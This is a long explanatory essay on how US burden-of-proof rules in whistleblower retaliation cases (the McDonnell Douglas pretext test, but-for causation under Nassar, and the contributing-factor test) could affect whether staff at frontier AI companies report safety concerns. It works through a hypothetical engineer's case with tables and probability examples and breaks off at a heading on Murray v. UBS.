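# How burden-of-proof rules affect whether AI lab staff report safety concerns

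## How a claim of retaliation is decided

In employment law, retaliation means punishing an employee for reporting wrongdoing or danger. The US Congress has legislated against it industry by industry rather than in a single law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, investigates complaints under 25 statutes, on subjects ranging from railways to securities fraud. The states also have their own laws.

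Employers who dismiss someone for making a report rarely admit it. They give another reason, and a judge or jury must decide whether to believe it. The outcome then depends largely on the burden of proof, which determines who must prove what, and how firmly. Some laws require the employee to show that the employer's stated reason is not the true one. Others require the employee to show only that the report played some part in the dismissal, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Lawyers and legislators disagree about which rule is better and how much either affects people who are still deciding whether to speak.

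In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable AI models), most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the usual laws protecting whistleblowers fall short because they "focus on illegal activity", and no regulation yet covered many of the dangers that worried them (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, had put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments,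 including an anonymous channel for raising concerns and an end to agreements that forbid criticism. None of the four concerned the burden of proof, which is a reason not to assume that it is what keeps AI staff quiet.

### The engineer

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier AI company learns that her colleagues skipped a model evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do, which the company's own rules required. Skipping it broke no law. She tells her manager. Six weeks later the company dismisses her for sharing an internal document with a colleague who had no clearance to see it. She did share the document, but the company had only warned other staff who did the same thing.

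Her report concerns a safety failure that threatens serious harm but breaks no law. Real employees have raised similar concerns. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin cites complaints that OpenAI rushed the testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024. Luskin argues that federal law should protect people who report that a company has bypassed its own safety protocols.

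### What an employee must show

An employee who claims retaliation must usually establish four things. OSHA lists them in the manual its investigators follow, and they are much the same in most American whistleblower laws.

The first is a protected report, meaning a disclosure that the law protects because of its subject, its recipient and the employee's belief in it. OSHA advises that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a violation had occurred or could occur is generally enough, even if the employee is wrong, and that a complaint to the employer generally counts, as does one to a regulator. The engineer's difficulty is the subject of her report. If no statute covers a warning about a lawful lapse, her claim fails here, whatever the rule about causation.

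Next, someone who made or influenced the decision must have known of the report, or at least suspected it. Investigators may infer this from the circumstances. For example, if a complaint concerns the only lathe in a plant, and one person operates it, the employer can work out who complained. If a supervisor recommends a dismissal because of the report, OSHA attributes the supervisor's knowledge and motive to the executive who signs it, even if the executive did not know of the report. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory. The engineer spoke directly to her manager, so she should meet this requirement if the manager was involved in her dismissal. She would not meet it if a security team acted alone and had never heard of her report.

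The third element is an adverse action, which covers anything an employer does that could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. Dismissal qualifies, and so can a demotion, a threat, blacklisting with other employers or a transfer to duller work.

Last, the employee must show a causal link, which lawyers often call the nexus, between the report and the adverse action. Nobody disputes that the engineer was dismissed, and her manager heard her report, so if the law protects that report, her case will depend on this element.

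### Why the causal link is hard to prove

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss an employee at any time, for a good reason, a bad one or none. Under this rule, called employment at will, the engineer has to tie her dismissal to a reason that the law forbids. Showing that it was a harsh penalty for sharing one document is not enough. The same is true under the exceptions that state courts have made. In California, an employee can sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, such as one for refusing to take part in price fixing. *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction for such claims, requires the employee to prove every element.

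The employer holds most of the evidence. Direct evidence, such as a termination letter that gives the report as the reason, is rare, so claims usually rely on circumstantial evidence. OSHA tells its investigators to look at how soon the adverse action followed the report, whether managers showed hostility towards the report, whether the employer punished other people less for the same conduct, and whether its explanation is false or has changed over time. They also check whether the company followed its own disciplinary procedure. Nearly all of this evidence has to come from personnel files, internal messages and current employees' memories. The engineer may know about the earlier warnings only because colleagues mentioned them. A lawsuit would let her lawyers demand the records, but she has to decide whether to sue before she has seen them.

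She has two of the signs on that list, the six-week gap and the lighter treatment of other staff. Both help her, the second more, because a coincidence of dates is easier to explain away than a difference in punishment. But the company could answer that her document was more sensitive than the ones her colleagues shared, or that it had tightened enforcement after a leak. Unlike many employers in these disputes, it can also point to misconduct that really happened.

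Her manager may have resented the report and also been honestly alarmed about the document. Lawyers call a case with evidence of both a retaliatory and a legitimate reason a mixed-motive case. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2013), another standard jury instruction, applies to such cases. To decide one, a court often has to determine what the managers would have done had there been no report. The Supreme Court required this for one class of retaliation claims in 2013, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, she argued that it is particularly difficult for trial courts to decide what would have happened had the employer's thoughts been different.

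### Burdens and standards of proof

When a question is that hard to answer, it matters a great deal who loses if nobody can answer it. The New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains that "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a rational decision-maker to act on. A party that fails to do so can lose before the case reaches a jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. The party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or the answer is "simply too difficult to find", in the words of a dictionary definition that the New York Courts quote.

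An employer can often meet a burden of production easily. The engineer's company would only need to produce its document policy and a record of what she shared. A burden of persuasion would require the company to convince the jury that it dismissed her for breaking that policy, or that it would have dismissed her even if she had not reported a safety concern.

The standard of proof sets how convinced the judge or jury must be. The two standards that matter in retaliation cases are preponderance of the evidence, which is the ordinary standard in civil cases, and clear and convincing evidence. Preponderance requires that a claim be "more probably true than not true", according to the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* describes clear and convincing evidence as leaving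 jurors with a firm belief that the claim is highly probable, and ranks this standard above preponderance and below proof beyond reasonable doubt.

When OSHA investigates a complaint, its staff first check whether the employee has alleged all four elements of retaliation. They then gather evidence from both sides and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. OSHA treats this standard as somewhat lower than a preponderance of the evidence because a full hearing can follow. An employee may therefore persuade the agency and still lose before a judge.

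### The scale of causation rules

Legislatures and courts have also set different rules for how much the report must have mattered. The table lists these rules from hardest on employees to easiest. Its last column assumes that some law protects the engineer's report.

| Rule | What the employee must show about the report | Where it applies | When the engineer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | It was the only reason | Tennessee's Public Protection Act | The document played no part in her dismissal |
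| But-for cause | Without it, the adverse action would not have happened | Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act | She proves that, had she kept quiet, the company would not have dismissed her |
| Motivating factor | It was a substantial reason, perhaps among others | Six federal environmental statutes | The report was a substantial reason, and the company cannot prove it more likely than not that it would have dismissed her anyway |
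| Contributing factor | It played some part | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 15 other statutes that OSHA enforces | The report played some part, and the company lacks clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway |
| Presumption of retaliation | It came before the adverse action, often within a set period | Some state laws | The company fails to rebut the presumption |

People often confuse the first two rules. A but-for cause is one without which the adverse action would not have happened, and an event can have several. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a sex discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a but-for cause need not be the sole or primary cause. The test is whether the outcome changes when one fact is changed at a time. If the company would have let the engineer off with a warning had she shared the document but not reported the skipped evaluation,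 her report is a but-for cause of her dismissal. If the company would also have kept her on had she made the report but not shared the document, sharing the document is a but-for cause too. With both causes present, she loses under a sole-cause rule but wins under a but-for rule, provided she can prove what the company would have done.

In 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four, over Justice Ginsburg's dissent, to apply the but-for rule to retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination (SCOTUSblog, *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar*). OSHA reads the word "because" the same way in three statutes it enforces, including section 11(c), its general protection for workers who report unsafe conditions.

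OSHA uses "motivating factor" to mean a substantial factor in the decision. A contributing factor can be much smaller. OSHA defines it, in a federal appeals court's words, as anything that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". The employee also does not have to prove ill will. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, does not have to show "retaliatory intent", according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*.

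A presumption of retaliation treats an adverse action after a report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. It relieves the employee of proving causation at the start, rather than lowering the degree of causation required. It belongs at the easy end of the scale because the employee has the least to prove.

The three rules in the middle are more alike than their names suggest. Under the motivating-factor and contributing-factor rules, the employer can still win with the same-action defence, by proving that it would have taken the same action had there been no report. This is the but-for question with the burden of persuasion moved from the employee to the employer. Suppose the engineer has shown that her report played a substantial part, but the jury thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Under a but-for rule she loses, because she had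 to get that figure below 50. Under the motivating-factor rule she also loses, because the company has shown that its version is more likely than not. Under the contributing-factor rule she wins, because the company must show that its version is "highly probable", and 60 per cent is hardly that. Courts attach no number to that phrase, but if it meant 75 per cent, every such case between 50 and 75 would come out differently under the contributing-factor rule than under the other two.

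On these figures, shifting the burden of persuasion while keeping the preponderance standard changes the result only when the jury is exactly undecided, because the party with the burden then loses. The shift helps employees more than this suggests, since a jury may well be undecided when records are missing and the managers' account is impossible to check. Still, most of the arithmetical gap between the but-for and contributing-factor rules comes from requiring clear and convincing evidence. That gap could be smaller in real cases, since jurors do not calculate percentages.

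The engineer went to her manager before any of this applied. She did not know then that she would be dismissed or what reason the company would give, and she may never have heard of the contributing-factor standard. A causation rule could have influenced her only through what she expected to happen, or through what her employer refrained from doing because of what it expected. Which rule, if any, would have made her more willing to speak?

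## The case for making employees prove pretext

Employers generally prefer the pretext test because it leaves the burden of persuasion with the employee throughout the case. The Supreme Court devised it in 1973 for a claim of race discrimination, and judges later extended it to retaliation. The test sorts evidence but does not determine how much a report must have contributed to the employer's decision. In 2013, the Court chose but-for causation as the standard for retaliation claims under Title VII, so an employee who brings one usually has to satisfy both rules.

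### The three steps

The plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) was Percy Green, a Black civil rights activist who had lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer. He blamed racism and took part in illegal protests against the company. When it advertised for staff again he applied, and the company turned him down because of the protests. Green had no direct evidence that race was the real reason. The Court set out three steps by which a plaintiff in his position could prove a case:

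1. The employee presents a prima facie case, which means enough basic facts to suggest an unlawful motive if nobody explains them. In a retaliation case these are a protected report, an adverse action and some causal connection between the two.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for what it did.
3. The employee proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that this reason is a pretext, meaning that it is not the true one.

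A prima facie case of discrimination is "not a high bar", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). The employer's step is easy too. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the employer carries only a burden of production, so it does not have to prove that it acted for the reason it gives.

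If the judge or jury then disbelieves the employer, the employee does not automatically win. The Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) that disbelief allows a finding of discrimination but does not require one, because an employer may lie to hide something embarrassing but lawful, such as a personal grudge.

Some lower courts went further and required separate proof of the unlawful motive even from employees who had shown that the employer's stated reason was false. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age discrimination case. William Corbett, in *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025), quotes the resulting rule that a prima facie case, together with enough evidence that the employer's justification is false, "may permit" a finding of discrimination. An employee with that evidence will therefore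 often reach a jury, but the jury can still side with the employer.

The test was originally meant to help employees. It forces the employer to commit to a reason, which the employee can then attack. If the employer later changes its reason, the employee can use the change as evidence. Corbett, a law professor at Louisiana State University, quotes the Court's 1985 statement that the test's purpose is to give the plaintiff a day in court "despite the unavailability of direct evidence", but agrees with critics that the test has generally worked against employees before trial.

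### But-for causation in retaliation claims

In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), physician Naiel Nassar alleged that his former employer had blocked him from a hospital job because he had complained of a supervisor's bias. Five Supreme Court justices held that he had to prove he would have got the job if he had not complained. Showing that retaliation was one motive among several was not enough.

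The majority relied on the word "because" in Title VII's ban on retaliation and on the ordinary tort rule that a plaintiff must show the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Four years earlier, in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, the Court had read "because" in the age discrimination statute to require this same showing, known as but-for causation. It had also refused to make the employer prove that it would have acted the same way regardless of age. Congress had added an easier "motivating factor" standard to Title VII in 1991, but only for discrimination claims.

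That reasoning explains what a statute means when Congress has said nothing more about causation. It does not show that but-for causation is the better rule, and Congress has chosen a different rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and many other whistleblower laws.

OSHA followed *Nassar* in interpreting section 11(c), which also depends on the word "because". Its 1973 rule had accepted proof either that the complaint was a substantial reason for the adverse action or that the action would not have happened without it. OSHA's *Discrimination Against Employees Exercising Rights* (2021) removed the "substantial reason" option, leaving the but-for standard that the agency's investigators had already been using since 2016.

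Under section 11(c), the Secretary of Labor brings the lawsuit, so government lawyers have to prove but-for causation on the employee's behalf. Twenty-two states and territories, including California, run their own workplace safety programmes for private employers, and OSHA lets them keep a causation test that is easier to meet than the federal one, but not adopt a harder one.

### The engineer's claim

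Suppose a law that uses the word "because" covers the engineer's warning about the skipped evaluation, and a court applies the pretext test. She should be able to establish a prima facie case, since her dismissal came only six weeks after her report.

The company then produces its document policy and a log showing what she shared. It does not yet have to explain why it only warned her colleagues.

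She now has to show that the document was not the real reason. She did share it, so she cannot say that the company invented the misconduct. But an accurate reason can still be a pretext if the employer would normally have overlooked the conduct. Green was in the same position because he had joined the protests. The Court said that evidence that the company had kept white employees after comparable acts would be especially relevant. The engineer's best evidence is of the same kind, so the records of the earlier warnings are very important to her case.

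If company records show that an employee's colleagues shared equally sensitive files and kept their jobs, a jury could conclude that the company used the document she shared as an excuse to fire her. If the jury instead finds that the company had mixed motives, she has to persuade it that her manager's alarm about the document would not have led the company to fire her on its own, and she loses if the jury cannot decide.

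Her case may never reach a jury, because employers usually ask for summary judgment, a ruling before trial that the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. Federal appeals courts differ on what an employee needs at that stage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit accepts a "convincing mosaic" of suspicious timing, shifting explanations and patterns of bias. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has a stricter "pretext-plus" standard, which requires the employee to show both that the stated reason is false and that discrimination was the real motive. The Supreme Court reversed a Fifth Circuit judgment in *Reeves*.

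### What employers fear from an easier test

The best argument of principle for the but-for rule is that a law against retaliation should leave people who report no worse off, but should not give them extra job security. If a company would have dismissed an engineer for sharing a document even if she had not raised a safety concern, her report did not make her worse off. Reinstating her would put her in a better position than a colleague who shared the same document but kept quiet about safety.

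Most supporters of easier tests accept that principle, which the same-action defence exists to apply. They dispute who should lose when nobody can tell what would have happened without the report. On that question, employers make practical arguments.

In *Nassar*, Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion described an employee who knows that dismissal for poor performance is coming. The employee makes an unfounded discrimination complaint to forestall it, then calls the dismissal retaliation. Kennedy also warned that an easier test could encourage frivolous claims and take resources away from real ones. Law firms that represent employers welcomed the decision. Akerman hoped it would end what the firm called "a standard practice from the employee playbook". BakerHostetler wrote that poor performers may use baseless retaliation claims "as a smokescreen to interfere with legitimate discipline",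 and noted that retaliation claims filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, had nearly doubled in 15 years.

A rise in claims could equally mean more retaliation, or more employees who knew their rights, so it does not show how many claims were baseless. An employer that had decided on a dismissal before the complaint will often have dated emails, performance reviews or a draft termination letter to prove it, which could satisfy even a demanding standard of proof. Kennedy's scenario is more troubling where a manager has put up with poor work for months without writing anything down. A complaint then makes an overdue dismissal look like revenge, and the manager has little evidence to show otherwise. Neither Kennedy's hypothetical nor the law firms' remarks can establish how often employees behave as Kennedy describes.

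The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put more weight on cost. Its litigation arm told the Court in *Nassar* that under a mixed-motive test, employers would have to pay off people with baseless claims because trials are slow and costly. It also predicted that they would adopt needless policies that made managers wary of legitimate business decisions. UBS made a related argument in *Murray*, saying that without proof of retaliatory intent, innocent employers could be liable for legitimate personnel decisions. The Court ruled unanimously against UBS, based on the wording of a statute that sets out the contributing-factor test.

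The Chamber's prediction depends on which cases judges can dismiss before trial. If an employee has to offer evidence of pretext, a judge can dismiss a weak case without a trial. If she only has to show that the report played some part in the employer's decision, more cases will survive, and an employer may settle even if it expects to win at trial. Michael Steinberg, a partner at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, told Bloomberg Government that losing the pretext test "would remove some of the predictability", since courts like tests with elements that a party has to show.

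Corbett, who would welcome the end of the pretext test in discrimination cases, largely agrees with its defenders about the effects: more claims, more lawyers willing to take them, fewer summary judgments for employers and more settlements. They disagree about which cases would make up the increase. The Chamber considers the additional suits baseless, while Corbett thinks many are claims that courts now throw out because the evidence does not fit the prescribed steps. Win rates alone will not settle the disagreement, because a stricter rule keeps the disputed cases from reaching a verdict.

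### Dismissing people who mishandle dangerous secrets

A frontier AI company could also argue that some of what its staff handle would be dangerous in the wrong hands, including the files that make up a trained model and the details of how the company protects them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, reflects the same concern by protecting reports of security flaws that could let outsiders, including foreign actors, steal an AI system. A company that finds an employee passing sensitive files to people without clearance may have to act within hours. If a recent safety complaint makes dismissing the employee legally risky, managers may hesitate, and a leak could harm people far outside the company.

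To prove in open court that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, the company might also have to explain why her document was so sensitive, which could reveal information worth protecting. Under the pretext test, the company can start with a short statement of its reason, and the engineer then has to show that the reason is a pretext.

This is a serious argument for letting companies dismiss people quickly, but a weaker one for making employees prove pretext. None of the usual burden-of-proof rules forbids a company to dismiss someone for a security breach. A company that treats all such breaches alike can prove that it does so from its disciplinary records, and judges can seal documents or close a hearing to protect secrets. The engineer's employer would struggle because it had only warned others for the same conduct. It would have to explain why unauthorised sharing was dangerous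 enough to justify dismissing her but not her colleagues. Her document may have been more sensitive than theirs, but the company is far better placed than she is to show that.

The law firm Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, raised a further worry about AI in its analysis of the bill, warning that companies could face complaints about "safeguards deemed insufficient, or other subjective concerns". A court can check a report of a crime against a statute, but it may have nothing comparable for a report of a dangerous but lawful lapse. In a company full of people who worry about AI risk, almost anyone facing dismissal could point to some warning they once gave. A strict causation test would at least filter those claims later on.

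Requiring employees to prove pretext would be a poor way to filter out unfounded reports, because it would also filter out well-founded warnings from employees who could not prove a manager's motive. The definition of a protected report does this more directly. Fisher Phillips says the bill covers failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" and excludes disclosures made in bad faith. The firm also tells employers that one of their best defences is a thorough process showing that the adverse action was "fair, consistent, and justified". An employer that follows this advice has less to fear from carrying the burden of proof.

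### Two justices against the test

The most prominent recent attack on the pretext test came from Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, two of the Supreme Court's most conservative members. They dissented on 10 March 2025 when the Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, in which a dismissed employee alleged religious discrimination. Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had made the test "out of whole cloth" and that few precedents had caused more confusion, Law & Crime reported.

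Thomas expanded on this three months later in a concurring opinion, again joined by Gorsuch, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Servs.* (2025). The Court held unanimously that employees from majority groups need no extra evidence to prove discrimination. It assumed without deciding that the pretext test was a proper tool before trial. Thomas doubted this, finding no basis for the test in the text of Title VII or any other source of law. He wrote that the Court had designed it for trials before a judge, yet lower courts now use it mainly to decide summary judgment. At that stage, the federal rules require courts to decide only whether there is a genuine dispute about the facts, but the test is worded in terms of proof by a preponderance of the evidence. He also objected that the test makes courts separate direct from circumstantial evidence, which they don't do in most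 civil cases.

Corbett thinks some of this goes too far. A judge decides alone both in a trial without a jury and on summary judgment, so a test designed for one is not obviously wrong for the other, and the Supreme Court has not objected in the decades that lower courts have used it before trial. He accepts Thomas's conclusion for a different reason, which is that the test makes employees prove more than Title VII requires. The statute lets them win a discrimination claim by showing that bias was only part of the employer's motive.

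That reason does not fit retaliation claims neatly, since under *Nassar* a partial motive is not enough. But a version of it does apply, because an event can have more than one but-for cause. The petition in *Hittle* used this point to question whether an employee must disprove the employer's stated reason at all (SCOTUSblog's *Hittle v. City of Stockton, California*). If the document and the engineer's report were both but-for causes of her dismissal, she should win under *Nassar*. She could still lose before a judge who reads the pretext test literally and asks her to show that the document was not a true reason. Thomas wrote that the test appears to fit only cases in which the employee blames a single unlawful motive.

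Defenders of but-for causation can therefore give up the pretext test and keep their principle largely intact. They would lose a convenient way to end cases early, which is much of what employers value in the test.

### Where the test stands

The Supreme Court has so far left the *McDonnell Douglas* test unchanged. On 8 December 2025 it denied a former fast food manager's petition about pretext and motives at summary judgment, in a case that included family and medical leave claims (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Denies Former Manager's Petition Questioning Retaliation Evidence*, 2025). On 12 January 2026 it declined a direct request to reconsider the 1973 precedent (Gurrieri, *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*, 2026).

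The January petition came from Julio Licinio, a former dean of medicine at a state university in Syracuse, New York. The university removed him as dean in 2019 but kept him as a professor at a lower salary, according to Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*. His lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, say the university did this a month after he complained about a cut to his wife's pay. A refusal to hear a case does not mean the justices approve of the lower court's ruling. Four justices must vote to hear a case, and only Thomas and Gorsuch have publicly asked to revisit the test.

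Thomas had also written in *Ames* that lower courts were free to proceed without the test, and some have moved that way. Woods Rogers' *One Year After Ames* describes *Pratt v. Wisconsin Aluminum Foundry*, in which the Seventh Circuit said that neither plaintiffs nor courts have to use it. The judges asked whether a reasonable jury could infer discrimination from the evidence as a whole. In *Hollis v. Morgan State University*, the Fourth Circuit revived part of a claim because the trial judge had ignored biased remarks that did not amount to direct evidence. In *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District*, the Fifth Circuit declined to read *Ames* so broadly.

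The Fifth Circuit returned to the subject on 3 August 2026 in *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company*. Brandon Holloway, who coordinated waste shipments for the company, said he had told a manager that its paperwork broke federal and state regulations, and had also complained to the manager of racial discrimination. The manager denied that either conversation took place. Within weeks of the alleged complaints, the company dismissed Holloway, citing breaches of its procurement rules and about $215 of personal spending on a corporate card. Holloway asked the court to abandon the pretext test. The judges replied that "however convincing this call may be", the court's own earlier rulings bound them.

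Holloway then lost under the test. His retaliation claim relied mainly on timing and on his account that the company had earlier told him the card spending did not warrant dismissal. The court wanted "significant record evidence" beyond timing and did not find it, partly because an audit had turned up another breach of the procurement rules shortly before he lost his job. He also believed that colleagues of another race were treated better, but he admitted that this belief was based on how he and other people felt, and he had not used the lawsuit to seek records of how those colleagues were treated. The engineer's case would look much like his unless she could obtain the records of her colleagues' warnings.

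Under the contributing-factor test, if Holloway had convinced a jury that he made the complaints and that they played some part in his dismissal, Procter & Gamble would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. It might have had that evidence, since he admitted misusing the card and the audits were on file. But it would have had to explain why the penalty went up, and a jury would probably have judged the explanation. His separate claim under Louisiana's whistleblower law would have failed under any causation rule, because that law protects only employees who can prove an actual violation.

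Two of the three judges, James Ho and Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod, added that they would welcome a chance to revisit the test. In an opinion Elrod joined, Ho wrote of the 1973 decision that "it's wrong. And in more ways than one." A panel of three cannot overrule the circuit's precedents, so the change would have to come from the full Fifth Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could write the test into law, limit it or abolish it. If the courts abandoned it, employees who sue for retaliation under Title VII could present their evidence in any form, but they would still have to prove but-for causation, and only new legislation is likely to move that burden to the employer.

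## The case for the contributing-factor test

Congress shifted the burden of persuasion for federal employees in 1989 and has since done the same for workers in many private industries. A 1978 law already banned reprisals against federal employees who disclosed misconduct, but the courts made those employees prove that the disclosure was a "significant" or "motivating" factor in the action taken against them. Judge Clevenger wrote in *Marano v. Department of Justice* (1993) that Congress came to see this as an "excessively heavy burden" that had made the 1978 law ineffective. Senator Carl Levin cited surveys showing that the law had done little to encourage or protect whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 therefore required employees to prove only that the disclosure was "a contributing factor", and required the agency to prove that it would have acted the same way without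 the disclosure.

Congress extended these two steps to the nuclear industry in 1992, by amending the Energy Reorganization Act. In 2000 it added them to an aviation law, at section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, for employees who report breaches of air safety rules. That section became the template for later laws, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the collapse of Enron and which applies the section's burdens of proof. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025) explains that laws on railways, trucking, antitrust, tax and money laundering borrow the section in the same way. Other laws, including those on nuclear power, food and consumer products, set out the two steps in their own text. The test is also in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

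### What counts as contributing

At the first step, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report was a contributing factor in the adverse action. OSHA defines a contributing factor as anything that "tends to affect in any way" the outcome. That definition comes from a statement that sponsors of the 1989 Act put in the congressional record, and the Federal Circuit, which then heard all appeals under the Act, adopted it in *Marano*.

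Frederick Marano was a drug enforcement agent in Albany, New York. In January 1990 he and five colleagues signed a memorandum accusing their two supervisors of misconduct and mismanagement. An inspector confirmed the accusations. He also found that Marano had been running the office in the supervisors' absence, and recommended moving Marano and both supervisors out. The agency transferred Marano to New York City and left the other five signatories where they were.

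An administrative judge accepted that the agency had wanted a "clean sweep" of the office's leadership and had not held the memorandum against Marano. The judge ruled against Marano, finding that the state of the office, rather than his disclosure, had caused his transfer. The Federal Circuit reversed. Clevenger reasoned that the memorandum had prompted the investigation and that its content had given the agency its reason for the transfer, so the disclosure contributed even if nobody resented it. Marano did not have to prove a retaliatory motive. The agency could still win by proving that it would have transferred him had it learned about the office from someone else.

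This reading would help the engineer if her report led to her dismissal indirectly. Suppose the company looked into the skipped evaluation, searched the team's files and found the log of the document she had shared. Even if her manager felt no hostility, her report would still have prompted the search that got her dismissed. Under *Marano*, that should be enough to shift the burden to the company.

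Federal employees have a further advantage. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lets them prove the first step with circumstantial evidence, such as that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to infer a connection. The engineer has that kind of evidence. Section 42121(b) contains no such sentence, and lawyers disagree about whether private employees can rely on the same evidence.

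### How employers prove the same-action defence

At the second step, the employer must prove the same-action defence by clear and convincing evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Supreme Court in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), described the method for assessing this defence as changing one fact at a time, as in *Bostock*. The court imagines an otherwise identical employee who made no report and asks whether the employer would have kept that person.

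If the report revealed a fact, the court asks what the employer would have done had it learned that fact another way. UBS, the Swiss bank, asked the justices to consider an employee whose report of wrongdoing drives away her only client. The bank argued that her employer would be liable for eliminating her job despite meaning her no harm. Sotomayor answered that the employer would win easily if it would also have cut the job had the client left for some other reason.

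According to PEER, an organisation that supports public employees, judges in cases brought by federal employees weigh the strength of the agency's evidence for its decision and of any motive the officials involved had to retaliate. They must also consider the employee's evidence. The Department of Labor removed an employee, Robert Whitmore, for what it called disruptive and insubordinate behaviour, and an administrative board agreed that it would have removed him even without his whistleblowing. Judge Reyna of the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the board had excluded or ignored evidence that Whitmore needed to make his case.

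The engineer's company only warned several colleagues whose cases were otherwise identical. Unless it can explain why it treated the engineer differently, its own records are evidence against the defence.

Employers can sometimes use the defence early. Section 42121(b), as quoted in the DOL Administrative Review Board's *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway*, requires the Department of Labor to dismiss a complaint without investigating if the employee has not made a basic showing that the report contributed to the employer's action. The Department also cannot investigate if the employer supports the defence with clear and convincing evidence at that stage. A company with a termination letter dated before the report can therefore try to end the case before an investigation.

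### The two tests in numbers

Suppose a jury thinks it 60 per cent likely that the engineer's report played a part in her dismissal, and 55 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. These figures are compatible because a report can play a part without changing the result. The jury therefore sees a 40 per cent chance that the report played no part, a 15 per cent chance that it played a part but made no difference, and a 45 per cent chance that it was decisive.

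Under a but-for rule the engineer loses, because the probability that she would have kept her job if she hadn't reported is only 45 per cent. Under the contributing-factor test she passes the first step, because the probability that her report contributed to the dismissal is 60 per cent. The company then has to show that it would have dismissed her anyway, and the probability of that is only 55 per cent. If clear and convincing evidence means about 75 per cent, the company falls well short and she wins.

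The table varies the three figures.

| Report played no part | Played a part but made no difference | Was decisive | But-for rule | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 55% | Employee wins | Employee wins |
| 40% | 15% | 45% | Employer wins | Employee wins |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | Employer wins | Employee wins |
| 55% | 5% | 40% | Employer wins | Employer wins at the first step |
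| 10% | 70% | 20% | Employer wins | Employer wins at the second step |

An employee wins under the but-for rule when the chance that her report was decisive is above 50 per cent. Under the contributing-factor test, she wins when that chance is above 25 per cent and the chance that the report played some part is above 50 per cent. She therefore wins only under the contributing-factor test when her report probably played some part and had a 25 to 50 per cent chance of being decisive. Anyone who would win under the but-for rule also wins under the contributing-factor test, since a decisive report by definition played a part.

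In a hundred cases with the engineer's figures, the but-for rule would wrongly deny 45 employees a remedy. The contributing-factor test would compensate all hundred, including 55 whom the employer would have dismissed anyway. At these figures, the test produces more mistakes than the but-for rule, and the employer pays for them.

Anyone who prefers the contributing-factor test must think that leaving retaliation uncompensated is worse than wrongly finding against an employer. At the 25 per cent threshold, for every employee who lost her job because of a report, there are three whose employers would have acted anyway. Setting the threshold there implies that one uncompensated act of retaliation is as bad as three wrongful findings against employers. (If clear and convincing evidence meant 80 per cent, the ratio would be four to one.) That is hard to defend if only the two parties count, but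 easier if a wrongly dismissed employee's colleagues learn to keep quiet about a danger to other people. Sotomayor gave much the same justification, writing that Congress had chosen the test for fields in which public health or safety may depend on whistleblowers feeling able to come forward.

### Murray v. UBS

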